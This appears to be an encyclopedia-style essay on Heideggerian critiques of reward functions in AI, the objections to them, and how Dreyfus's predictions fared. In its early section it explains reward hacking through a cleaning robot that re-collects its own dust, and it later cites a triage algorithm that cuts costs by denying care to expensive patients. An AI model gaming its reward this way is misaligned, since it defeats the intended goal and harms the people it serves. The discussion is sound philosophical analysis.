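# Objections to Heideggerian critiques of reward specification in AI

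## What does the Heideggerian critique say about reward functions?

Heideggerian critiques of reward specification are arguments, based on the work of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), that something goes wrong when people express human values as a score for an AI system to maximise, however well they write the score. The critics question the assumption that a score can represent a value at all, whereas most research on AI alignment treats a bad score as the problem and a better one as the remedy. Few of the critics discuss reward functions by name. Their arguments mostly concern technology in general or other parts of machine learning, so applying them to reward functions takes some extra steps.

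### Rewards, written and learned

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an AI system does, and training uses that number to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, the designer of a robot that cleans a living room might award it 1 point for each gram of dust it picks up and subtract 50 points for each object it breaks. The robot tries various movements, the training algorithm makes the ones that earn more points more likely, and after many rounds the robot cleans in a way that scores well. It can learn to do this without any idea of what a clean room is. If it can empty its dustbag, it can also score well by collecting the same dust again. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, which *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines as exploiting loopholes to maximise reward without achieving the intended goal.

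Points arrive over time, so designers usually have the system maximise a sum in which later points count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point earned a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now. A robot that earned one point at every step forever would have a discounted total of 100 instead of infinity.

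Designers can write a reward by hand when they know what to measure, such as dust, points in a game, or whether a program passes its tests. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a tactful answer from a chatbot, so developers learn the reward from human comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score $r$, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))})$. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A leads by 2 points, it is about 88 per cent. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward specification includes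 both writing and learning a reward function meant to express what people want.

### Heidegger on the Rhine

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger starts from the ordinary view that technology is a means to an end and a human activity. He calls this view correct but thinks it misses what sets modern technology apart, which is how things show up for the people who live with it. His best-known example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The plant makes the river supply pressure to turn turbines, which drive machines that produce current, and a network of cables stands ready to send the current out. Within that chain the Rhine is a supplier of water power. The old wooden bridge also served a purpose, joining the banks for hundreds of years, but it did not make the river part of itself. Heidegger allows that the Rhine may still be a river in a landscape, but only as something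 the holiday industry keeps available for tour groups.

Heidegger calls what the river has become standing reserve (*Bestand*), meaning stock kept available for further use. Enframing (*Gestell*) is his name for the modern way in which things show up as such stock. It is neither a machine nor something anyone decided on. Engineers dam rivers, but they did not cause rivers to look to them like energy waiting for release. Heidegger thinks that people become standing reserve too, and he cites talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic. Enframing is harder to escape than it looks. In *Martin Heidegger on Technology*, Sanderson imagines someone who opposes felling the trees in a state park because hikers would lose a place to enjoy, which only exchanges one use of the trees for another.

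Enframing goes with a habit of mind that Heidegger, in 1955, called calculative thinking. People who think this way plan, count and compare prospects to serve a purpose they already have, and they can do so without using numbers. He contrasted this with meditative thinking, in which people reflect on the meaning of what they are doing. He held that people need both, but worried that calculative thinking might one day be accepted as the only kind.

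The critique rests on a distinction between ontic and ontological claims. Ontic claims are about particular things and their properties, such as how many cubic metres of water pass the dam each second or how many points the robot gets per gram. Ontological claims are about what it is for things to show up as they do, such as the river as a power supply or a pleasant home as a quantity of points. A better flow meter can correct ontic claims about the river, but it doesn't affect the ontological ones.

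### Five claims

Applied to reward functions, these ideas give the critique its five claims.

1. A reward function fixes in advance what can count as good.
2. It makes values commensurable, that is, comparable on a single scale, so that a gain in one can offset a loss in another.
3. Better methods refine the calculation without leaving it.
4. A system trained this way cannot ask whether to optimise.
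5. The main danger is that people come to see their own values as parameters.

The fullest recent statement is *The Metaphysics We Train* (posted November 2025, revised February 2026), in which Heman Shakeri, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, reads the working parts of modern machine learning through Heidegger's vocabulary. He places himself in the line of Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher who argued that machines following explicit rules could never grasp context the way people do. Dreyfus often doubted that the engineering would work, but Shakeri grants that it does and asks what a system is doing when it succeeds, so his case does not depend on AI failing at anything in particular. He calls his reading an interpretation that finds structural parallels between mathematical operations and Heidegger's concepts, and he does not say that the two are the same.

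Most of his examples are network architectures and loss functions. A loss function is supervised learning's counterpart to a reward. It measures error as a number, which training reduces.

Claim 1 comes from Heidegger's idea of projection (*Entwurf*). Before Newton could measure a force, he had to conceive of nature as a system of measurable space and time governed by mathematical laws. Shakeri treats the choice of an architecture and a loss as the same kind of step, because it determines what can count as a pattern or an error before any data come in. He does not say this of rewards, but the argument extends easily to them. The cleaning robot's reward covers dust and breakages. The score does not depend on whether the room feels welcoming or whether a child's half-finished railway should stay on the carpet, so no amount of training on that score can reveal either to the robot.

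Shakeri thinks projection in machine learning differs from Newton's in four ways. It emerges from training without anyone formulating it, nobody can read it off the finished network, it has far too many dimensions to picture, and once deployed it changes the behaviour it predicts, as a recommender system does. This describes a learned reward model well but a handwritten reward badly. Anyone can see that the robot's rule treats a broken vase as equal to fifty grams of dust, and can object to it. In that respect a handwritten reward resembles Newton's F = ma, which Shakeri gives as an example of a projection open to inspection and debate. Claim 1 is therefore more troubling when developers have learned the reward from raters.

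Shakeri does discuss RLHF. He argues that a chatbot trained on the pooled preferences of anonymous raters ends up with an averaged public voice, which he connects with *das Man*, "the They", Heidegger's name for the impersonal public whose opinions people adopt without thinking. This levelling of opinion might be bad, but it is not the same as turning values into resources.

The robot example is enough to illustrate claim 2. The robot's reward is the grams of dust minus fifty times the number of broken objects, so one broken vase exactly cancels fifty grams of dust. An RLHF reward model makes similar trades less openly, by combining whatever the raters cared about, whether honesty, kindness or brevity, into one number per answer. Shakeri's own leading example is softmax, a step inside language models that turns a list of scores into shares adding up to 1, so that more attention to one word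 means less for the others. He discusses values themselves only late in the paper. He writes that they are incommensurable, and that anyone who encodes them as optimisation targets turns them into resources to be maximised and so misunderstands what they are.

He comes closest to attacking reward specification directly in that sentence, but he gives no argument for its premise. The mathematical half of claim 2 is hard to dispute, since a rule that assigns one number to each outcome puts all outcomes in a single order, but the philosophical half, that values do not belong in such an order, needs support from elsewhere.

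*Culture in the Code* (2026), a paper that applies anthropology to AI alignment, offers limited support. It does not object to optimisation in logistics and route planning, but it argues that elsewhere optimising undermines what it is supposed to serve, because the value of some goods depends on nobody optimising for them. For example, a man who visits a sick friend to keep up his friendship score has changed what the visit is. This argument does not need incommensurability, however. Someone could think that friendship and money can be compared on one scale and still hold that pursuing friendship as a target spoils it.

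Engineers can answer claims 1 and 2 by improving the reward. They can add a term for the toy railway, forbid broken vases outright instead of penalizing them, or recruit more raters from more places. Claim 3 is the critique's reply to such fixes. Shakeri grants that Bayesian methods, fairness constraints and interpretability tools are real advances, but concludes that each adds ontic complexity and leaves enframing unchanged. He doesn't list better reward functions, but his reasoning also applies to them. Heidegger's remark about the tour groups is similar, because the Rhine is still on call even when tourists value it for something other than electricity.

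Claim 3 also separates the critique from the familiar worry that proxies, the measurable quantities designers use in place of what people care about, can be inaccurate. If claim 3 is right, even a perfectly accurate reward function would be open to the critique. Claim 3 depends entirely on the distinction between ontic and ontological claims, so readers who find that distinction empty will think the same of the claim.

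Claim 4 concerns the trained system rather than the method. One of Shakeri's cases is a medical triage algorithm that optimises for lower costs and succeeds by denying care to expensive patients. Engineers would say that somebody misspecified the objective. Shakeri agrees but thinks this explanation is incomplete, because the system also had no standpoint from which to judge that cutting costs was the wrong thing to do. He attributes this to its lack of what Heidegger called Care (*Sorge*), the concern with what matters that belongs to a being who faces death.

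Shakeri cites two features of reinforcement learning as evidence. The first is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, much as a short life might. But designers include it so that an infinite sum will converge, and when an episode ends the agent begins another. The second is the value function, a learned estimate of future reward. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has compared emotion to a value function, citing patients with prefrontal brain damage who deliberate endlessly because nothing matters to them. Shakeri accepts that both help narrow a search, but he argues that the agent has nothing at stake in its estimate, whereas a person fears a cliff because the fall could kill them.

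Shakeri does not assume that people reliably do better than AI systems. Corporations chase quarterly returns, and bureaucracies chase whatever they can measure. But a manager who correctly implements an algorithmic work schedule may still feel that something is wrong, and this unease can lead her to question the task itself. Shakeri identifies it with Heidegger's *Angst*. An AI system as currently conceived has no such unease to prompt that questioning.

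It is hard to tell how much claim 4 predicts. Shakeri says that his appeal to Care describes what kind of entity is prone to the failures seen in these systems, and that it does not compete with statistical explanations of why they fail. But he also writes that these systems cannot recognise when a problem should not become an optimisation problem, which sounds like a prediction about what they will do.

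Claim 5 comes in the paper's conclusion, where Shakeri fears that people who set out to build simulated minds will degrade themselves into simulated machines. They will treat their own values, anxieties and mortality as adjustable parameters in one global loss function. He does not expect a machine to become a hostile mind. Heidegger had described a similar reversal, in which man orders everything else as stock until he counts as stock himself, while imagining that he is lord of the earth. In the living room example, the danger would be that the household began to judge its home by the robot's score.

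This claim does not follow from the other four. A designer can write a reward for a robot without using it in her own deliberations, just as a cook can use a thermometer without judging a meal by its temperature alone. Whether people do keep such measures out of their own thinking is partly an empirical question, and Shakeri offers no evidence on it. He still calls the alignment problem a pseudo-problem and says people should treat AI as equipment, with someone responsible for its use, although he opens the paper by saying that he does not aim to identify failures or prescribe solutions.

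### A wider Heideggerian view of AI

Heideggerians can make their case without relying on reward functions, as Iain Thomson does in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (Cambridge University Press, 2025). He starts from Heidegger's view that each epoch of Western history rests on a basic understanding of what it is for anything to exist. On this reading, the present understanding comes from Nietzsche and holds that everything is force striving against force, with no end beyond keeping force in play. If so, things have no meaning of their own, and the remaining question is how to get the most out of them while putting in the least. Thomson calls this drive the "optimization imperative". He sees it at work when students cheat with AI, because cheating is rational once they regard education as a way to get the best-paid job with the least effort.

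Thomson largely agrees with Shakeri about the systems themselves: language models have no world, nothing matters to them, and there is nothing it is like to be one. He also locates the danger in people. He imagines made-to-order stories that cast the reader as hero and are about 70 per cent as good as the work of the best writers, and asks whether readers will learn to settle for them. He thinks the condition Heidegger called the greatest danger would be worse. In that condition, people forget that things could ever show up as anything but resources, and don't realize they have forgotten it.

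Shakeri and Thomson disagree about where to look for enframing. Shakeri finds parallels to it in particular formulas. Thomson insists that no machine or device contains the essence of technology, because the understanding of things as resources came before the machines and prepared the way for them. On his view, a reward function would be a symptom of enframing, and studying its formula closely would reveal little. He adds that people can use cameras, synthesisers and even ChatGPT in ways that resist enframing. This seems to imply that the same reward function could belong to enframing in one setting and not in another, which is hard to reconcile with the way Shakeri's paper supports claims 1 and 2.

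Thomson also goes further than Shakeri on value. He reads Heidegger as rejecting, among other things, the modern picture of human subjects who bestow value on a world that has none in itself. Applied to reward functions, that objection would cover both the common scale and the prior idea that people have values that they could then enter into a machine. Shakeri, by contrast, still speaks of human values as things that need protecting.

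They also differ about what AI can achieve. Thomson, writing in early 2025, thought superintelligent AI was not close and expected machine writing to stay far below the best human work for the foreseeable future. Shakeri accepts that the engineering has succeeded, and none of the five claims depends on a forecast like Thomson's.

### Four objections

Few published replies address reward functions directly, and many of the objections to the critique began as objections to Heidegger's account of technology or to earlier critiques of AI. One objection is that the critique can't be falsified if every improvement to a reward function is only more enframing. Another is that it restates Goodhart's law in more difficult language. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. A more practical objection is that the critique gives engineers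 nothing to build. The last is that it confuses measuring a value with dominating it, when a person can put a number on something and still respect it.

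## Could anything count as evidence against the critique?

Suppose engineers rewrite the cleaning robot's reward so that it accounts for toy railways, reflects the tastes of a thousand households and includes an estimate of its own uncertainty. According to claim 3, the new reward is still a case of enframing. Readers who distrust Heidegger tend to find this suspicious, because it is hard to see what the engineers could have built that would have changed the verdict. Some conclude that the critique is meaningless, some that no observation could refute it, and some that it turns every objection into support. People often confuse these charges, but each needs its own evidence, and one can apply to a view without the others.

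### Meaningless, unfalsifiable or self-sealing

Rudolf Carnap, a German philosopher who belonged to the Vienna Circle, accused Heidegger himself of writing sentences without meaning. In *The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language* (1932), he held that the statements of metaphysics are meaningless in the strictest sense of the word. They are not false or badly supported, because they don't state anything. On his account, a sentence can fail in this way because it contains a word that nobody can connect with any observation, or because it joins meaningful words in a way that breaks the rules of logic. His best-known example is Heidegger's sentence "The nothing itself nothings." In an ordinary sentence such as "Nothing is outside", the word "nothing" looks like a name but works as a denial that there is any $x$ that is outside:

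$$\neg \exists x\; \text{Outside}(x)$$

Carnap's complaint was that Heidegger had taken "nothing" for the name of something and then invented a verb for what it does.

To apply this charge to the critique, someone would have to show that "standing reserve" or "enframing" has the same defect, which looks difficult. Heidegger explained standing reserve with a power plant and a bridge, and someone who has followed the example can see that a battery farm fits the description better than a bird table does. "Enframing" is vaguer, but people understand it well enough to argue about cases. Carnap also became less strict within a few years, when he adopted a principle of tolerance that lets people set up any language they like provided that they state its rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that he motivated the principle by considering two mathematical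 languages he had built. By that standard, the critics should give a rule for applying the word "enframing", which is a fairer demand than a proof that it means anything.

The charge of unfalsifiability comes from Karl Popper, who thought that a theory is scientific only to the extent that observation could refute it. He criticized the psychologist Alfred Adler's theory by imagining a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. If the theory fits both men equally well, neither man's behavior is evidence for it.

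To show that a claim is unfalsifiable, a critic has to show that it is compatible with every possible observation. But Popper used falsifiability to separate science from other subjects, and he did not think that everything else was nonsense. No observation could refute "people should keep their promises," for example. According to *A contextualist solution to the demarcation problem*, most philosophers now also think that any single criterion is too rigid to mark off science. Few Heideggerians would deny that claim 3 is philosophy, and a critic who proved only that it is unfalsifiable would have shown no more than that.

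A self-sealing view has a worse problem. In *Here be Dragons*, Maarten Boudry (2011) distinguishes two ways such views are protected, in a chapter based on a paper with Johan Braeckman. An immunising strategy is an argument that believers bring in from outside to protect a belief. When Christ did not visibly return in 1873–74, for example, Jehovah's Witnesses who had predicted the event decided that he had come as an invisible spirit. An epistemic defence mechanism is part of the belief itself. Conspiracy theories have one, because believers can take a lack of evidence for the plot as a sign of how well the plotters have hidden it.

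Boudry points out that scientists also protect their theories, by surrounding a central claim with auxiliary assumptions and adjusting those first when evidence conflicts with it. Following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, he objects only when the adjustments do nothing except save the theory. To show that a view is self-sealing, someone needs to find an actual objection and show that the view's defenders treat it as support without any independent evidence. The view might still be true, since real conspirators do hide evidence, but its defenders can't count those objections in its favour.

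### Advances that change nothing

There are several places to look for this pattern in Shakeri's paper. One begins with mean squared error, a common loss function that penalises a prediction by the square of its distance from the truth. Suppose half of a shop's deliveries arrive at 8 am and half at 6 pm. A model that always predicts 8 am is right half the time and ten hours out the other half, so its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts 1 pm is five hours out every time, so its average is 25. Training therefore favours predicting 1 pm, even though no deliveries arrive then. Shakeri compares this to what Heidegger called levelling (*Einebnung*), in which the public reduces different ways of living to a standard average.

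Engineers can fix the problem with a mixture density network, which predicts a whole distribution and can put one peak at 8 and another at 6. Shakeri counts this as a valuable advance but adds that such networks still reduce the world to probability distributions, and so remain within enframing. His complaint had been about averaging, but once the network stops averaging, he objects to its use of probability instead. He could reply that he had two complaints all along. The shop's missing 1 o'clock delivery would then support only the complaint about averaging, and he would need another example for enframing.

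Shakeri treats confidence and doubt in a similar way. Training with cross-entropy, another common loss, can make a classifier assign extremely high confidence even in borderline cases. He likens this to *Gerede*, Heidegger's term for idle talk that passes on received opinion with unearned certainty. Bayesian methods address the problem by tracking uncertainty in the model's parameters. Shakeri agrees that this is useful, but says it only turns uncertainty into one more thing to calculate and optimise.

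The clearest case is temperature, a number $T$ that divides a language model's scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. If two words have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 88 and 12 per cent when $T = 1$. At $T = 10$ they are nearly even, at 55 and 45 per cent, and at $T = 0.5$ the first word gets 98 per cent. Shakeri interprets the nearly even probabilities at high temperature as levelling and the lopsided ones at low temperature as idle talk. Opposite settings therefore receive much the same diagnosis, as Adler's two men did.

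Shakeri treats fairness constraints and interpretability tools the same way. A bank might require its lending model to approve two groups of applicants at rates no more than 5 percentage points apart, then look for the most accurate model that meets the limit. Shakeri calls such work ethically motivated and important in practice, but objects that it turns justice into a constraint in an optimisation problem. Interpretability tools, which reveal what a network is responding to, in his view make enframing more transparent but leave it unquestioned.

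None of this is self-sealing yet. The claim that triangles have three sides fits every triangle because it is true by definition, and Claim 3 can be read the same way. If "enframing" means working by calculation, then Bayesian statistics and adding up a grocery bill are both cases of it. Engineers would not dispute Claim 3 on this reading. The problem arises when someone infers from it that people who adopt these methods treat uncertainty or justice as stock. A loan officer could treat the 5-point limit as an alarm and still see each refused applicant as a person with a grievance. Whether she does depends on what happens at the bank, and the formula for the constraint is the same either way.

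Boudry calls this manoeuvre a motte and bailey, a term from the philosopher Nicholas Shackel. In a medieval castle of this kind, people lived on open land (the bailey) that was pleasant but hard to defend, and retreated to a stone tower (the motte) when attacked. Here the motte is the claim that fairness methods calculate, and the bailey is the claim that they make justice into a resource.

Shakeri allows that some things lie outside optimisation. He names procedural justice, contestability (a right to challenge an automated decision and have a human review it) and participatory design (in which affected communities help build a system). To his credit, something can therefore count as not enframing. But he says that researchers who turn to these approaches implicitly acknowledge what his reading makes explicit, and he attributes the approaches' marginal position to the pull of the calculative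 paradigm. Both methods that optimise and methods that don't therefore support his reading.

That would be fine if Shakeri had a rule that sorted the methods in advance, just as a theory of acids can gain support from litmus paper turning either red or blue. He gives no such rule. Suppose the household meets, argues about vases, and votes to raise the penalty for breaking one from 50 points to 200. The family has used a participatory process to produce a reward function, and Shakeri's account doesn't settle whether this takes them outside enframing or further into it.

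### Diagnosing the objectors

Philosophers of technology met the same difficulty before anyone applied Heidegger to neural networks. From the 1970s, many of them stopped writing about technology as a whole and began to study particular technologies, a change the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis named the empirical turn. Don Ihde, the American philosopher who founded the school of postphenomenology, even denied that technology has an essence. He thought that what a device is depends on how people use it. For instance, when gold prospectors left sardine cans in New Guinea, local people wore them as ornamental headgear.

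Ihde argued that not all technologies fit Heidegger's description, citing musical instruments among his counterexamples. He called Heidegger's analysis useless because it gives the same result for playing an instrument as for genetic manipulation. Peter-Paul Verbeek objected that Heidegger looked only at what must be in place before a technology can exist. A car depends on stocks of oil, steel and asphalt, but driving one also changes how a person experiences the road and thinks of herself.

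Jochem Zwier, Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens (2016), in *Phenomenology and the Empirical Turn*, question the standard behind Ihde and Verbeek's claim to describe technologies more adequately than Heidegger did. Ihde and Verbeek can't mean that their descriptions match what technologies essentially are, or how any mind must think of them, because they have given up essences of both kinds. They can only judge a description by what it does for people. Ihde says that the more biting criticism of Heidegger's analysis is that it has no utility, and Verbeek recommends his own theory partly because it helps designers anticipate the effects of their work. According to Zwier, Blok and Lemmens, usefulness is also the chief standard by which things show up under enframing. They conclude that postphenomenologists who dismiss Heidegger's question as insufficiently useful unwittingly affirm enframing.

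Defenders of the critique can quote Ihde on utility to support their diagnosis of him, which gives them better grounds than a conspiracy theorist who treats a missing document as proof of a cover-up. They also say that they are not condemning anyone, and they accept criticism of Heidegger's descriptions of particular technologies. Still, their diagnosis doesn't answer Ihde's question, because whether a violinist's violin shows up for her as stock doesn't depend on his reasons for asking.

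Ihde's word "useless" made the reply easier than it should have been. He meant that the analysis could not distinguish between two very different activities. A chart that shows land and sea in the same colour is useless in this sense, and a sailor who complains about it is not treating the coast as a resource. Ihde could have made the same objection without the word. His critics might then have traced his interest in accuracy to what Heidegger called the theoretical attitude, in which a researcher stands back and treats the subject as an object to describe correctly. If they had, Ihde would have had little left to object with, because appealing to either accuracy or usefulness would illustrate the view he was trying to refute.

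In *Beyond Instrumentalism* (2023), Federico Lagdameo similarly charges that Ihde's school and its main rival have unwittingly fallen back into seeing technologies as mere instruments. Part of his evidence is a remark by the philosopher Joseph Pitt that the empirical turn forced people to look at what they can do with their technologies. Because both papers use the word "unwittingly", a philosopher's sincere denial is not evidence against the charge. Assessing the charge requires some independent sign, such as a description of what the accused would have written if it were false.

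Zwier, Blok and Lemmens end with open questions, including whether all technical making belongs to enframing and whether an artefact can itself change how things show up. They ask, for example, how the camera obscura relates to the early modern picture of reality as extended matter. If some making falls outside enframing, Ihde's musical instruments might be examples. Their argument therefore leaves more room for counterexamples than Shakeri's treatment of machine learning does, although it is closed to critics who object from outside phenomenology.

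### Feenberg and Thomson on essence

Andrew Feenberg agrees with Heidegger that technology is not neutral, but objects in *From Essentialism to Constructivism* that Heidegger's argument is so abstract that he "literally cannot discriminate between electricity and atom bombs", or between agricultural techniques and the Holocaust. Heidegger himself had compared the last two in a 1949 lecture. Feenberg calls this essentialism, which he defines as interpreting something that belongs to a particular period through a concept that stands outside history. He accepts that technical activities must share some traits, but he objects to deriving a whole theory of history from them and complains that they give designers no criteria for doing better.

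Thomson defended Heidegger against this charge in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology* (2000). He argued that by the "essence" of technology Heidegger meant the way things have come to make sense to people in the present age. This could change, whereas philosophers since Plato have usually used "essence" to mean whatever stays the same. On this reading, Heidegger's remark that the essence of technology is nothing technological is no stranger than saying that height is not high. Thomson suggests that this brings Heidegger closer to Feenberg's own position than Feenberg realised.

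Thomson also denies that Heidegger wanted people to give up their devices. Heidegger recommended *Gelassenheit*, or releasement, which means using devices while staying free to put them down. Thomson's example is the Amish, who may live with a new device for years before deciding whether it will strengthen or divide their community. They have accepted electric barbecues and rejected cars, and some leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls won't interrupt their time together.

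This answers the charge that Heidegger believed in a timeless essence, and largely answers the charge that he rejected technology. It doesn't answer the complaint about electricity and atom bombs, because a concept can be historical and still be too coarse. "Twentieth-century", for example, is a historical description that fits both penicillin and nerve gas. A reviewer of Thomson's *Heidegger on Ontotheology*, the book in which he developed his case, agrees that Heidegger was not simply ahistorical but allows that Heidegger's thinking may not be concrete enough for some purposes, perhaps including Feenberg's.

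A coarse concept can be accurate, as "mammal" is for both mice and whales, but it can't explain why one case it covers differs from another. Shakeri's triage algorithm denies care to expensive patients, while the cleaning robot at worst misses some crumbs. If both belong to enframing in the same way, then enframing can't be what makes the triage algorithm so much worse, and the critic needs another concept to explain the difference.

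Feenberg replied in *Constructivism and technology critique* (2000) that nostalgia clouds Heidegger's work, whatever his followers say. In a further response, *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology*, he argued that Heidegger's judgements of particular technologies, which Thomson admits were flawed, came from a flawed ontology. This reply is important because, on this view, ontic facts can count against the ontological account. If an ontology repeatedly leads a careful thinker to misjudge dams and motorways, that is some reason to doubt it. Stump (2000), in *Socially constructed technology*, goes further and agrees with Feenberg that case studies by historians and sociologists refute the essentialist account.

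Thomson and Feenberg came to disagree about what a counterexample would prove. Heidegger occasionally wrote favourably about modern technology, as when he described a motorway interchange as something that could put people in touch with a meaningful world. Hongyu Li and Yilin Hu (2025), in *Heidegger on Freedom and Technology*, report that Thomson thought one such case was enough, and that Feenberg replied that one case does not prove a rule. Both were right, because one case refutes the claim that Heidegger condemned all modern technology but doesn't show how to recognise other exceptions. Li and Hu think the wider debate has achieved little, partly because the two camps read the same texts and evidence in opposite ways. They note that Feenberg eventually traced his dissatisfaction to Heidegger's critique of modernity, so the argument may never have been mainly about technology.

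Thomson's historical reading has an advantage that neither side made much of. If enframing began at some point, historians can look for counterexamples from before then. Heidegger held that an old windmill was different from a power plant because it did not extract energy from the wind in order to store it. Yet the Domesday Book of 1086 lists thousands of English watermills and records what many of them brought in each year, which looks rather like a government taking stock of its rivers. A Heideggerian might reply that rent from a mill is still not energy available on demand, which would be reasonable because other people can check that difference. It would be much less reasonable to dismiss every awkward document by saying that people of that age could not have seen their rivers that way.

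### Interpretation, explanation and diagnosis

Shakeri has a good reply to much of this. He describes his paper as an "interpretive mapping" and says that people can read a loss function philosophically, much as they might read a novel or a painting. Nobody asks what experiment would refute a reading of *Hamlet*, so if claim 3 is an interpretation, it may be a mistake to ask for evidence against it.

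One way people judge interpretations, however, is by applying them to something else. If a reading of *Hamlet* as a play about grief works equally well for *The Comedy of Errors*, it has not revealed much about *Hamlet*. Some of Shakeri's readings pass this test. His contrast between Newton's laws, which anyone can inspect, and a trained network, which nobody can, would fail if someone swapped the two. His reading of the temperature dial does badly because he finds a Heideggerian failing at both ends and doesn't say what a good setting would be.

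Another of his comparisons does separate the cases. He considers the objection that animals are optimisers too, since some neuroscientists think that brains work by minimising prediction error. He answers that a zebra minimises error as part of a life that it can lose, whereas an AI system has nothing at stake beyond the loss function. The distinction is real, but it means that two systems can do the same kind of mathematics and deserve different verdicts, which weakens an argument that relies so heavily on parallels between Heidegger's concepts and particular formulas.

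The defence works only if Shakeri's argument is an interpretation, and he doesn't always describe it that way. As an interpretive mapping, the argument has to show that Heidegger's vocabulary helps people notice things about machine learning. A reader could accept that without expecting anything new of any AI system. But Shakeri also says that the absence of Care is "genuinely explanatory" and accounts for certain limitations better than purely technical explanations do. Since he is now comparing explanations, an engineer can fairly ask what his predicts that a technical one does not.

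When defending the stronger claim, he calls it an "ontological diagnosis" that does not compete with statistical explanations. This makes the claim much easier to defend, but he soon goes back to using the lack of Care to explain the triage failure, and adds that no better algorithm will close the gap.

Saying what kind of thing something is can explain it. If a farmer wonders why an animal has never had young, "it's a mule" is a helpful answer, even from someone who knows nothing about chromosomes, because people can recognise a mule by other signs and mules almost never breed. If many mules had foals, the explanation would fail. Shakeri's diagnosis could work in the same way if there were some sign that a system lacks Care other than its failure to question its objective. He offers one when he writes that a model cannot care unless it can rot. This suggests a bold prediction, that no system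 without a mortal body will ever question what it has been set to do.

If he accepts that prediction, observation could refute his diagnosis, and he is entitled to call it explanatory. He might instead say that a system that refused a task and gave good reasons would only be simulating a question. No behaviour could then refute the diagnosis, but the diagnosis would no longer explain why the triage algorithm behaved as it did, because a system without Care could have behaved well.

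### Which of the five claims could be wrong?

Claim 1, that a reward function fixes in advance what can count as good, is partly a matter of definition, since nothing outside the function can change the score. But evidence can bear on whether a robot trained on that score must be insensitive to everything else, because that depends on how training works. Evidence can also show whether developers fix a reward in advance or keep revising it as complaints come in.

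The mathematical half of claim 2 needs no evidence. The other half is that values do not belong on a single scale. Psychologists could find out how often people refuse to trade friendship for money, but a refusal shows only what people think about the trade, and they might be mistaken. Philosophers can still argue about the claim, and a good argument could lead someone to give it up.

Only claim 3 deserves the suspicion. If every method that calculates is enframing by definition, no observation can count against the claim, and it becomes self-sealing when its defenders treat each new method as a further sign of how far enframing has spread. (Engineers who blame every failure on a misspecified reward are open to a similar charge.) Defenders of claim 3 could repair it by saying what would count as leaving enframing. Shakeri's remarks on contestability suggest one possible test, that a developer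 has at least partly left enframing if the people affected by a score can overrule it for reasons it doesn't measure. Some systems would then pass and others fail, and claim 3 would be false of those that passed.

Researchers can test Claim 4, that a trained system cannot ask whether to optimise, if asking is a behaviour, such as objecting to a goal or proposing that a person decide instead. If asking requires the anxiety of a being that faces death, behavioural evidence cannot count against the claim. Defenders have to choose between these readings before they see the results.

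Claim 5 is the most clearly empirical of the five, because it predicts a change in people. But Heidegger feared that the forgetting would go unnoticed, so on this view someone who says she doesn't think of her values as parameters might be showing how far it has gone. Researchers could avoid this problem by watching what people do. They might show the robot's score to some households and hide it from others, then see after a few years which families still leave a half-finished railway on the carpet. If the two groups behaved alike, that would count against claim 5, unless its defenders replied that the change was too deep to show up in anything a family does.

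## Are the critique's factual claims about trained systems true?

Shakeri mostly offers an interpretation, but some of his claims about AI systems are true or false regardless of one's view of Heidegger. He writes that human feedback gives a chatbot the average voice of its raters, that discounting future reward has nothing to do with mortality, and that an AI system can only optimise the objective people give it. Hubert Dreyfus also made claims about AI that could prove false sixty years earlier, and enough time has passed to check his predictions.

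### Dreyfus's predictions

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and expected gold to follow. His targets included Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus thought the early programs had succeeded only where the rules were explicit and the possibilities few, and that people rely on abilities these programs lacked. A good chess player, for example, notices a promising part of the board before counting out any moves, and a listener settles the meaning of an ambiguous word only as far as the conversation requires.

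Dreyfus predicted how far digital computers could go with different kinds of task. He expected progress on rote association and on simple formal games such as noughts and crosses. He thought chess, go and difficult theorem proving would yield "to only a small extent", and he called everyday activities such as understanding natural language "totally intractable". He also wrote that the boundary of what digital computers could do was near, and that machines able to cope with ordinary situations would not be digital computers.

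Dreyfus was right about the next few decades. Simon's chess forecast came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programs that relied on explicit rules ran into the trouble Dreyfus had described. In 1984, for instance, the CYC project began writing out more than a million pieces of common sense, such as the fact that unsupported objects fall. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, reported that people no longer expected it to solve machine translation. He added that no program could yet answer open-ended questions about a text, interpret images, guide a robot through a messy environment or solve creative problems. He concluded that Dreyfus had been right in many respects.

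By late 2026, computers could do all of these things to a useful degree. Chatbots discuss texts and photographs, and driverless taxis carry passengers through busy streets. Programs beat the best human players at chess and go, and AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. These systems run on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong about both the boundary and the hardware. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh reached a similar conclusion some years ago in *AI prediction case study 2*. They credited him with seeing through the optimism of 1965 and understanding the problem of ambiguity, but thought he had made his predictions too extreme and failed to foresee that researchers would find new methods.

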